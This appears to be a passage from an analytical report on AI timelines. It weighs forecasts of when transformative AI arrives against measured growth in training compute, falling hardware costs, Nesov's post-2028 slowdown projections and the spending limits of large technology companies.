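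Aschenbrenner thinks several of the gains can happen only once. Companies can raise spending until a single cluster costs $100 billion or perhaps $1 trillion, but after that spending can grow only about as fast as the economy. Chip designers can specialise chips for AI, but eventually the chips will be fully specialised. He also expects algorithmic progress to slow once most of the available talent works on AI, though he calls this the most uncertain part. He says people can disagree about the median date, but the most likely single year should "certainly" be late this decade or so.

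Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, used the same slogan in a post for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), but by "bust" he meant a lower probability for each year after 2030. He argues that once compute growth slows, progress will have to come mostly from algorithms, where researchers will already have made the easier discoveries.

Patel's own forecast is less concentrated in the near term than the slogan suggests. He gives even odds that by 2032 AI will learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work. Half of his probability therefore lies after 2032, when compute growth should already have slowed. The probability for each later year can still be low, but only if that half is spread over a very long period.

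### If the requirement is not spread evenly

The worked example assumes that probability is spread evenly. Slower growth always gives a year less probability than faster growth from the same starting point would have, but that year can still have as much probability as earlier years, or more.

Suppose the lowest four orders of magnitude hold 20% of the probability, the middle four 60%, and the top four 20%. Each of the first three years of fast growth then covers 5.9%. By the end of the fourth year, developers have reached the middle four. If algorithmic progress holds, each of the next few years covers about 9.3% despite the slowdown, more than each of the first three. If algorithmic progress slows too, each covers 3.7%. Aschenbrenner's claim about the most likely year is therefore too strong, because it holds only if the orders of magnitude that developers are crossing now contain enough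 probability compared with later ones.

Cotra's 2020 estimates of the compute needed to train transformative AI put much of the probability in the middle of the range. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of that year, took about 10²³ FLOP. Growth of 10.7-fold a year for six years would bring effective compute, measured by 2020 methods, to roughly 10²⁹ FLOP, and four more years would bring it to about 10³³. That is past her median for short horizons but well short of her median for long ones. She gave the most weight to the medium-horizon hypothesis, which lies between them. With these weights, developers could reach the most probable part of the range just as growth slowed.

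Cotra has since revised those weights. In the dialogue that Habryka hosted in 2023, Kokotajlo argued that most training could use short horizons, with practice on relatively few long tasks. He imagined 100 trillion examples of predicting the next moment and 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds each. If a moment is about a second, the two parts use about the same amount of compute, so adding the long tasks doubles the compute needed for training instead of multiplying it by a million. Cotra agreed that this kind of training had become the default expectation.

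Kokotajlo and Cotra still disagreed about how much more compute was needed. Kokotajlo doubted that AI able to replace a remote engineer at OpenAI, and to think ten times as fast, required 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) more training compute than GPT-4. Cotra thought that sounded about right. If all the probability lay within the next six orders of magnitude, each year of fast growth would cover almost 20% of it, and four years would cover 78%. The case for a peak in this decade is therefore strongest for people who think little more compute is needed, and they would expect early dates anyway.

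### If compute is not what is missing

Convergence Analysis' *Pathways to short TAI timelines* separates two assumptions behind such forecasts: that training compute will grow fast enough, and that compute will remain the main constraint on AI progress. The second is harder to test because developers have increased compute and improved their methods at the same time.

Patel himself doubts it. He has spent over a hundred hours trying to build AI tools for his podcast, and he finds that a model can't learn from his feedback the way a new employee does. It may improve during a session, but it loses what it learned when the session ends. He thinks that if AI progress stopped today, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear, even with much more data on how people do them.

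In a comment on Patel's post, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a human lifetime involves perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP of computation, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ FLOP soon, more than 3,000 times as much. If AI could learn as efficiently as people do with a similar amount of computation, developers would already have more than enough compute. In that case they lack a method, and there is no particular level of compute at which we should expect someone to find it.

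However, compute may still help, because more of it lets researchers run more experiments. Greenblatt also expects developers to make up for inefficient learning by giving AI far more practice than any person gets. He thinks AI will probably automate AI research before it learns on the job as efficiently as the best people. Slower compute growth would still delay progress, but the two are less closely linked than in the worked example. A forecaster who thinks the obstacle is a missing idea should put less probability on the next few years and expect a smaller drop when compute growth slows.

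### Giving the compute argument half the weight

Erdil doesn't need to name the missing ingredient to make his objection. The same doubt led him to give compute models even odds of being right in Habryka's dialogue, though he considered that fairly high for one class of models on such an uncertain question. He would roughly agree with Cotra about remote jobs if the models were right, but he expected a much longer wait if they were wrong.

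As an example of how easily he could miss something, he said he had once treated the total computation of evolution as a firm upper limit on the requirement. He later realised that only planets where evolution produced intelligence have anyone to make the estimate, so Earth may have been unusually lucky. The correction turned out not to matter much, but he saw no reason to think it was the last thing he had overlooked.

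Cotra replied that 50% was too low for such a broad class. The view that more compute will be enough covers agents built from language models, a full simulation of evolution, and many possibilities in between. She also thought that nearly all the people who had come closest to predicting when AI would become interesting had relied on compute, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec. She argued that recent progress should have moved people a long way towards the view that compute is enough, even if they had once given even odds that AI would stay uninteresting until researchers had some deep insight.

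Erdil agreed that the breadth of the class counted for something, but not enough to raise his probability far above 50%. As he understood it, Moravec had predicted in 1988 that AI would match the human brain around 2010. If AI instead did so around 2037, as Cotra's median implied, it would have taken more than twice as long as Moravec predicted. Erdil also said he would expect AI to become more interesting with more compute even if compute alone could never produce AGI.

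This last point seems right to me as a matter of logic but incomplete as a description of the evidence.

Steady improvement can't favour either view if both predict it. But the compute models would have failed if progress had stalled as compute grew, and Astral Codex Ten finds that it had not stalled up to early 2026. That justifies giving those models somewhat more than half the weight, though it doesn't settle whether AI will still lack something important when compute growth slows.

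Suppose we mix the two views by giving half the weight to the worked example and half to a constant annual chance of 1%, which has a median of 69 years. (The 1% is invented, because Erdil gave no such figure.) If algorithmic progress holds, the ten-year probability falls from 70% to 40%, and the median moves from about 6 years to 13. If it slows, the probability falls from 51% to 31%, and the median moves from about 9 years to 23.

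In the mixture, the annual chance also stays low for longer after it falls. If algorithmic progress holds, the annual chance in the original example recovers to 14.9% by year ten. In the mixture, it drops from 6.4% in year four to 3.9% in year five, and is only 4.8% in year ten. Each year without the event is evidence against the compute view, whose weight falls from 50% to 39% after four years and to 25% after ten. A forecaster who accepts Erdil's doubts should therefore give the next decade less probability, but has more reason to expect a low annual chance afterward. If that forecaster finds Cotra's reply persuasive and gives the compute view 75% of the weight, the ten-year totals rise to 55% and 41%.

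## Measured growth in training compute and the fall in hardware cost

In 2010, researchers at the University of Montreal trained a neural network with about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Fifteen years later, xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶, more than a trillion times as much. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown an average of 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and attributes most of that growth to higher spending. If budgets levelled off, the size of the slowdown would depend on how much growth comes from other sources, since chips can keep getting cheaper after spending stops rising.

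### The measured trend

The growth rate depends on which models are counted. All the figures in the table come from Epoch AI. The first four rows are estimates from data up to May 2024, and the last row is more recent.

| Models counted | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| The ten largest at any time | 2010–2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
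| The ten largest, after the 2018 slowdown | 2018–2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| The ten largest language models | mid-2020 to 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |
| Leading language models | since 2020 | 5× | 4–6× |

The slowdown around 2018 may be an earlier and milder case of a compute overhang running out. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that researchers had been running experiments that were small for the hardware they could get. Once they found that bigger models worked better, they scaled up quickly until training runs reached about 10²² FLOP and required large dedicated clusters. The evidence for this is thin. The date and size of the slowdown depend on small choices, such as whether to count two versions of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which spent most of their compute simulating games. Including them lowers the recent growth rate to 3.3-fold.

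Epoch AI summarises these trends as four- to fivefold growth in training compute a year and checks that rate against models released after GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. Growth at that rate gives 1–3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 4–8 × 10²⁵ by December 2023, when Google announced Gemini Ultra. The two models' estimated training compute is 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, respectively. The check is a little too easy, because Epoch AI used data from both models to estimate the growth rate. With only the data available before GPT-3, it would have used a range of three- to sevenfold a year, and its forecast for Gemini Ultra would have spanned more than an order of magnitude.

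A fairer check uses a model released after the analysis. Extrapolating the same two rates to February 2025 gives 2–6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI released Grok 3 that month, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### What outsiders can know about recent models

Few leading developers publish their training compute, so Epoch AI estimates it in several ways. The best method uses the size of the model and its training data. Each parameter takes part in roughly six operations for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model trains on. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so its training took a little under 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a developer keeps those numbers secret, Epoch can estimate compute from the number of chips and the length of the training run, as it did for GPT-4.

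The remaining methods are much rougher. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and from this Epoch AI concludes only that training took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. For some models only test scores are available, so Epoch AI estimates their compute from a curve fitted to models whose scores and compute are both known. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, was more than four times too high.

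Estimates of training compute can depend heavily on the method used. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Vladimir Nesov, who wrote *Slowdown After 2028*, estimates 3 × 10²⁶, about five times as much, based on the size of the cluster he thinks OpenAI used.

Errors of this size affect the trend less than the figure for any one model. If the compute estimate for the latest model is off by a factor of 2.2, a growth rate of fivefold a year measured over six years becomes 4.4-fold or 5.7-fold. The trend would be badly wrong only if most of the recent estimates were wrong in the same direction.

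There are few estimates of training compute for late 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI's newsletter article *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) notes that data on closed models are limited after early 2025. If training compute grew four- to fivefold a year from GPT-3 onward, the largest run would use between 2 × 10²⁷ and 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP by October 2026. The largest run that Epoch AI lists is still Grok 4. Either some company has trained a model with several times as much compute as Grok 4 and not disclosed it, or growth has slowed.

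There is some evidence for each. In Epoch AI's September 2025 conversation, Yafah Edelman already thought growth had probably fallen below fivefold. Grok 4 was essentially Grok 3 with more reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards success. This extra training took less compute than Grok 3 itself. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, companies were putting a lot of compute into experiments to find the best way to train a model before committing to a long, expensive run.

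The leading companies, however, have had the hardware for bigger runs. Epoch AI measures this hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing speed. By this measure, OpenAI had about 100,000 at the end of 2023, 400,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Edelman also believed that OpenAI had far larger clusters than it had used for a released model. She would add about a year to her date for a visible slowdown, because a product can come out long after its training run begins. The fivefold trend is therefore well supported up to early 2025 but mostly extrapolated after that.

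### Splitting the growth into its parts

Epoch AI has broken down the growth since 2018 into faster chips, more chips and longer runs. The speed of the chips rose by 1.41-fold a year, their number by 1.69-fold, and training time by 1.53-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, the growing number of chips accounts for about 40% of the total, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for the rest. (The product of the three is 3.6-fold, less than the 4.2-fold growth in training compute, because different models are missing from each series.)

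Training costs are a better guide than this breakdown to what would happen if budgets stopped growing, because the breakdown does not account for faster chips costing more. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the amortized cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1). Amortized cost charges each run only for the part of the hardware's working life it uses, so doubling a run's length doubles its hardware cost.

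Epoch AI's later *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and training compute grows fivefold. At those rates, a dollar buys 1.43 times as much training compute each year, close to the rate at which hardware gets cheaper.

To separate out the effect of longer training runs, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates how much compute each model could have had if its chips had run for exactly one year. That amount grew 3.2-fold a year, while actual training compute grew 4.8-fold, so longer runs contributed a factor of 1.5 a year. If hardware gets cheaper by a factor of 1.4 a year, that leaves a factor of about 2.3 of the 3.2-fold growth.

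| Part of the growth | Factor per year | Share of the total, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| More money in the hardware used for the run | 2.3× | 53% |
| Longer runs | 1.5× | 26% |
| Better price-performance | 1.4× | 21% |

The first row also includes two smaller effects, because developers may use a larger share of their hardware and get more out of each chip. For the 22 models with data, Epoch AI found that the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that developers achieve rose by about 10% a year. The figures in the table are uncertain, especially because the 3.2-fold rate has a 90% interval from 2.3 to 4.3. On the central estimates, spending accounts for over half of the total, and only about a fifth of the total would continue if budgets and run lengths both stayed fixed.

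Edelman's estimate is that training compute would grow 2.5- to threefold a year without longer runs. If total growth were fivefold, runs would have to have lengthened by a factor of 1.7 to 2 each year, more than her institute has measured. But she also thought fivefold was already too high. If total growth were 4.2-fold, dividing by 1.5 to remove the effect of longer runs would give 2.8-fold, in the middle of her range.

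### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

Since a later start brings better chips and methods, a developer who wants the best possible model by a certain date should not start too early. If chips and methods together make training *g* times more efficient each year, the best choice is a run of

*length in years = 1 / ln g*

where ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI assumes that price-performance improves 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold, so *g* is 4.05 and the longest worthwhile run is about 8.6 months. The 90% interval is 6 to 14 months, mostly because nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress very precisely.

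Training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach the limit around May 2027 at that rate. This implies that the typical leading run in May 2025 lasted a little over four months, about half the limit. The limit may be shorter because budgets are also growing, and a developer who cannot add new chips during a run gains even more by waiting. Epoch AI puts the limit at six months in that case.

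The formula also implies that the longest worthwhile training run gets longer if progress slows. If price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms only 1.26-fold, the slower rate in the earlier worked example, waiting a year gains much less and the limit rises to 21 months. A slowdown would therefore give developers a reason to train for longer, which would offset part of the slowdown for a while. For example, extending a run from three and a half months to a year would multiply training compute by 3.4. Developers could make that extension only once, and a company with a competitor close behind might not wait that long.

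### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

A developer can grow faster than the chip industry by using a larger share of the industry's output. This seems to have happened in 2025, when the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled and OpenAI's quadrupled, according to estimates in Epoch AI's May 2026 article. Even so, OpenAI was using only about 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of the year. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15–20%, and the five best-equipped developers less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, cloud customers, and uses such as social media recommendation systems.

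The room to grow by taking a larger share of the world's compute would not last long. If two companies together start with 20% of the total and quadruple their compute each year while the total triples, they have about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the total. They could reach that limit sooner because other leading developers want the same chips.

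The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI, but growth has slowed to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had not appeared in reported sales by July 2026.

Even the 2.5-fold rate depends heavily on spending. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital expenditure by about 70% a year, and price-performance has improved by about 49% a year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives 2.5. If spending stopped rising, sales of new compute would therefore grow by only about half each year, provided that hardware kept getting cheaper at that pace. (The total stock would grow faster for a few years, because each year's sales are still large compared with what is already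 installed.)

### How quickly hardware gets cheaper

Estimates of price-performance differ mainly in what they count. The long-run series in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) divides each chip's theoretical speed at 32-bit precision by its purchase price. It leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings, and also the faster, less precise arithmetic that developers now use for training. Epoch AI's analysis of the length of training runs uses a price-performance growth rate of 1.35-fold a year, with an interval of 1.25 to 1.47.

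Epoch AI reached the estimate of 49% a year by a different method, dividing the total computing power of all the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid, in constant dollars. The 90% interval is 36% to 66%, which overlaps with the older estimate, so this is weak evidence of an acceleration. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most buyers were still getting the H100 generation, and then roughly doubled each year as they switched to its successor, Blackwell. Because the three-year window begins with slow growth and ends after a jump, it can easily overstate the trend.

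A longer comparison gives much the same figure, though. The GB300, a Blackwell chip that went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and is about 200 times as powerful. That makes it 37 times as cost-effective, which over nine years is also an improvement of about 49% a year. Nearly all the improvement comes from newer designs replacing older ones, since the price of the H100 itself fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, or about 7% a year.

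Several things make the new designs cheaper per operation, and they differ in how long they can continue.

| Source of the saving | How it works | Can it continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Denser chips | More transistors fit on the same area of silicon | Yes, but the yearly gain is shrinking |
| Lower-precision arithmetic | Each number takes fewer bits, so the same circuits do more operations | Only until the numbers become too coarse |
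| Better packaging | Several chips and their memory sit close together in one unit, with less equipment around them | Probably for some years |
| Thinner supplier margins | Buyers pay closer to the cost of production | Once |

Transistor density has contributed the most. One commenter under *Slowdown After 2028* estimated that computing speed per unit of chip area had grown 1.35-fold a year at constant precision, with about 1.25-fold coming from fitting in more transistors and 1.1-fold from Nvidia's chip design. The commenter expected the gain from density to average 1.1- to 1.2-fold a year over the next two decades, because manufacturers are finding each step harder.

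Lower precision has added a large further gain. Nesov estimates that the clusters of 2024 could perform about twice as many operations with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Epoch AI's 49% figure excludes this gain because it multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits, so twice as many operations on numbers half as long count as no improvement. Developers who switch to shorter numbers therefore increase their compute faster than the price series indicates. But further gains are limited, because going from 8 bits to 2 allows only two more halvings and models need some precision to train well.

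Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay manufacturing partners to make them, so they avoid most of the markup that Nvidia charges. On paper, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e buys about 2.5 times as much performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300. Epoch AI warns that this overstates Google's advantage, because it compares Google's procurement cost with Nvidia's selling price. Some of the saving is real, though, and it applies to a growing number of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, chip designer Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the quarter before.

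Shortages can push prices back up. Epoch AI found that production of AI chips in 2025 was limited by packaging and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and not by the processors themselves. In the first months of 2026, the price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30%, which Epoch AI attributed in its May article mainly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies that rent their hardware, as both of these mostly do, got less compute for their money when they renewed at the higher price, even though the newest chips offered more performance per dollar than older ones. A year's rise in rents does not overturn a trend that has lasted for decades, but it does make the 1.4-fold figure a poor guide to any single year. The purchase-price series ends in 2025, before the increase.

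### Nesov's calculation

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov uses these rates to calculate how long growth would take after budgets level off. He starts with the hardware for the largest training run of its time and projects it in two-year steps. His costs cover whole training systems, including buildings and networking.

| Year | Training system | Speed (FLOP/s) | Cost | Compute for one run (FLOP) |
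|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | – | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | On trend | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| 2030 | On trend | – | $770 billion | – |

Nesov estimates that the speed of the systems grows about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. This is lower than Epoch AI's fivefold a year because Nesov holds the length of training runs at three and a half months. It is close to the 3.2-fold a year that Epoch AI found for runs of fixed length.

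Nesov puts the cost of the 2024 system at about $45,000 per 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The 2026 system costs about $55,000 per chip, but each chip is 2.5 times as fast, so the same speed costs $22,000. Price-performance therefore doubles in two years, or improves 1.42-fold a year. The cost of the whole system still rises 2.35-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become far more valuable by then.

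If budgets stop at $140 billion, compute grows only as fast as hardware gets cheaper. From 2022 to 2028 the speed of training systems rises about 2,000-fold. The time to repeat that increase is

*years = ln 2,000 / ln (growth per year)*

At 1.4-fold a year this gives 22.6 years, and Nesov accordingly puts the end of the second 2,000-fold increase at around 2050. (His 2028 system is slightly faster than $140 billion would buy at his own prices, but correcting this changes the answer by only about half a year.)

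Freezing budgets in 2028 would hardly change forecasts for 2030. With growth of 1.4-fold a year, training runs would still increase from his figure of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 to about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, the size Sevilla and Edelman expected for the end of the decade. The slowdown would matter for the 2030s, but only if a company first builds the $140 billion system.

Nesov does not particularly expect this future, but he wrote the post because he could not confidently rule it out.

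### How the replies change the 22 years

The result is sensitive to the growth rate, as a few values show.

| Growth in compute after 2028 | Years to grow another 2,000-fold |
|---|---|
| 1.2× a year | 42 |
| 1.36× (low end of Epoch AI's price-performance estimate) | 25 |
| 1.4× (Nesov) | 23 |
| 1.49× (Epoch AI's central estimate) | 19 |
| 1.56× (supply-side reply) | 17 |
| 1.66× (high end of Epoch AI's estimate) | 15 |

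The supply-side figure comes from a commenter who counted silicon instead of dollars. They calculated training compute by multiplying chip speed per unit of area, the area of AI chips the world makes, the share of those chips that one run uses, and the length of the run. For the next three years they expected growth of 1.35-fold in speed per area, 1.65-fold in production and 1.5-fold in the share, or about 3.4-fold in total, which is close to Nesov's figure. Later, they expected the share to stop rising and the other two to slow, with medians of 1.3-fold for production and 1.2-fold for speed, or 1.56-fold together. They also thought 1.2-fold for each was plausible, which would give 1.44-fold together and about 21 years.

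Nesov replied by relaxing his assumption about budgets. The biggest technology companies can now spend three or four times as much a year as the largest dot-com projects cost in about 2000, after inflation. If something similar happens again, and a company puts two years of investment into one training system, the system of 2050 could cost $840 billion instead of $140 billion. This sixfold increase would bring the end of the second 2,000-fold rise forward by about five years, to around 2045. That works out at growth of 1.55-fold a year, almost exactly the commenter's figure, which both agreed was roughly plausible. However, Nesov thought investment would probably fall in the early 2030s and then grow faster from a lower base.

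Cutting chip margins would make only a modest difference. Nesov calculated that avoidable chip margins made up at most about 60% of the cost of a 2024 system. Removing them entirely would buy 2.5 times as much compute for the same money, shortening the twenty-two years by a little under three. He later put Nvidia's margin at only about a quarter of the cost of a data centre, and removing that would save less than one year. If competition cuts margins before 2029, as Google's chips may already be doing, the extra compute will arrive during the years of fast growth, increasing the contrast with the 2030s.

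The same issue affects the estimate from the commenter who broke down the gains from density. Like Nesov, they arrived at 1.4-fold a year until 2045, but their figure included a fourfold saving from margins spread over the whole period. Without that saving, the rate is about 1.31-fold and the wait is 28 years. Nesov objected to this kind of correction in general. He suspects that the long trend in hardware consists largely of one-time gains, and that different people notice different ones at different times, so he trusts the overall trend more than any list of its causes. This is a reasonable defence of 1.4-fold as a starting point, since chips have kept improving even though forecasters have often struggled to say what would drive the gains, but it is weaker support for assuming the same rate for twenty years under unprecedented conditions.

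One such condition is flat spending. Another commenter pointed out that steady progress in chips seems to require ever more research, and that if chip sales stop growing, the research budgets of Nvidia and its suppliers will stop growing too. If each improvement is harder than the last, constant budgets should gradually slow progress. The commenter thought improvements in efficiency could fall to nearly zero, but that goes further than the argument supports, because a constant budget still pays for research, and by 2028 it would be very large. If efficiency improved 1.2-fold a year, the wait would be 42 years.

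Nesov answered that new chip technology takes many years to reach the market, so this decade's enormous investment may still be producing better chips in the 2030s. He added that spending would probably not stay completely flat. The two effects oppose each other, and there has been no earlier boom on this scale to show which is stronger. A range of about 15 to 30 years seems fair if hardware progress continues at roughly its historical rate, but the wait would be much longer if progress depends closely on rising sales.

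### The 2026 forecast and what companies built

Nesov made his 2026 estimate in the spring of 2025 from plans for a data centre that Crusoe was building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. The system he expected, at 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, is equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s. By November 2026 the largest known data centre was Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to xAI's successor SpaceXAI. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, somewhat more than Nesov expected.

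It is less clear whether anyone has used such a site for a single training run. At 40% of its theoretical speed, as Nesov assumes, a system of that size could reach his 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times the estimate for Grok 4, in about three and a half months. But SpaceXAI has been renting part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, and developers need much of their hardware for experiments and serving customers.

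Nesov's 2028 figure, equivalent to 15 million H100s, looks harder to reach at one site. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. Between Colossus 2 and Hyperion, the size of the largest site would grow a little over twofold a year, well short of the 3.55-fold in Nesov's trend. Nesov wrote in a comment under the post that a two-gigawatt system in 2028 seemed more likely than the five gigawatts his trend required, with the larger system coming between 2029 and 2031.

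A developer could still reach the 2028 figure by training across several sites, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI forecasts having more than ten gigawatts of total capacity by the end of 2027, and the system in Nesov's projection would use up to half of that. If the largest runs instead slip to 2029–2031, the fast growth lasts a little longer at a lower rate, and the slowdown is less abrupt than he calculated.

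## How much more money can be invested

Nesov doubts that anyone will pay $770 billion for a training system in 2030. That is slightly more than Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend on all buildings and equipment in 2026. In 2024 they spent about a third as much. If spending limits compute growth, the date of the slowdown depends on how much further these budgets can rise and who will pay.

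### What the companies spend

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the four companies' quarterly capital expenditure. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is 84% more than a year earlier and also 84% of their spending in all of 2024, so they spent about $250 billion in 2024. Tom's Hardware reported a Financial Times count of $410 billion for 2025. Spending therefore grew by a factor of about 1.6 in 2025, and it will grow by a factor of about 1.8 in 2026 if the companies keep to their plans.

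| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The four companies' spending plans rose until July and then fell slightly. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity it had ordered, not because it lacked money. The four had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves at most $225 billion for the last quarter, little more than they spent in the third.

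The totals for 2024 and 2025 are reliable because auditors check the companies' annual accounts. The 2026 quarterly numbers are unaudited company figures, and the plans are only forecasts. The totals also include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but this is at least partly offset because they leave out other large investors in AI, such as Oracle and SpaceXAI.

Revenue figures for the leading developers are even less reliable. OpenAI's finance chief said its annualized revenue for 2025 was over $20 billion. Annualized revenue is usually the latest month's revenue times twelve, so for a fast-growing company it exceeds actual revenue for the year. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's figure near $70 billion, although press reports six weeks earlier had put it only a little above $40 billion. Reuters reported in August, citing a single source,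 that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

### Cash and borrowing

Until recently the big technology companies could pay for their data centers with cash from their other businesses, but Alphabet no longer can. Its free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, was minus $9.07 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). It had been negative the quarter before, for the first time in Alphabet's 22 years as a public company. If Alphabet spent about 25% of its planned capital expenditure for the year in the third quarter, that spending was around 120% of its cash from operations.

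Alphabet covered the gap by issuing $28.7 billion of debt and selling $12.4 billion of new shares during the quarter, as Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) reports, and analysts expect its free cash flow to stay negative for about another year. Alphabet still plans to raise capital expenditure significantly in 2027. Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026) reports that Alphabet's quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running past 2031. Some of that may not be for AI, but a company with such long commitments can't cut its spending quickly.

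Microsoft has more room to increase its investment. In the same quarter, its capital expenditure was $45.2 billion and its free cash flow was $18.63 billion, down 27% from a year earlier, according to the Israeli news site ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. These figures imply that Microsoft spent at most about 71% of its operating cash flow on capital expenditure.

Bank of America estimates that the largest cloud companies will spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027 and end the year about $163 billion short, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Their operations would therefore bring in about $1 trillion, which is roughly the most the industry could spend from its own cash that year. That is only 1.4 times what the four companies plan to spend in 2026.

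Beyond that, they have to borrow or sell shares. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of debt in 2027. Adding that $400 billion to the trillion gives about $1.4 trillion, nearly double the 2026 total. This is a generous estimate, because the banks may be counting slightly different companies and the companies need some of their cash for other things. The companies could just about pay for one more doubling. A second, in 2028, would take close to $3 trillion, and most of the extra would have to come from AI earnings or new investors.

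AI's earnings are growing fast, though. Google Cloud, the Alphabet division that rents out computing power and sells AI services, doubled its revenue in a year to $30.7 billion a quarter, and its operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion. Some of that revenue presumably comes from AI developers who pay with investors' money, so it reflects investors' hopes as well as what final customers are willing to pay.

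### How long until spending runs into the size of the economy

The outer limit on AI investment is the share of economic output that people are willing to put into it, because large economies have more money than technology companies do. *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth* (Martens, 2024) cites an International Monetary Fund forecast that world output will reach $139 trillion in 2029. Assuming growth of 5% a year, including inflation, output in 2026 would be about $120 trillion. The four companies' planned investment is 0.6% of that and about 2.3% of US output, which is roughly $31 trillion, though some of the money goes to other countries.

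The time until spending reaches a given share depends on how much faster it grows than the economy:

*years = ln (target ÷ present spending) / ln (growth in spending ÷ growth in output)*

Both growth rates are yearly factors, and the target is the chosen share of 2026 output. If investment starts at $730 billion in 2026 and output grows 5% a year, the formula gives these waits in years.

| Growth in spending | 1% of world output | 3% | 10% |
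|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold a year | 1.0 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| 2-fold | 0.8 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.2 |

If spending grew 2- to 2.5-fold a year, it would pass 1% of world output in 2027, 3% in 2028 or 2029, and 10% in 2029 or 2030. The growth rate in the first row is closest to how total spending has grown, and it would delay the 10% date by at most about a year and a half compared with doubling.

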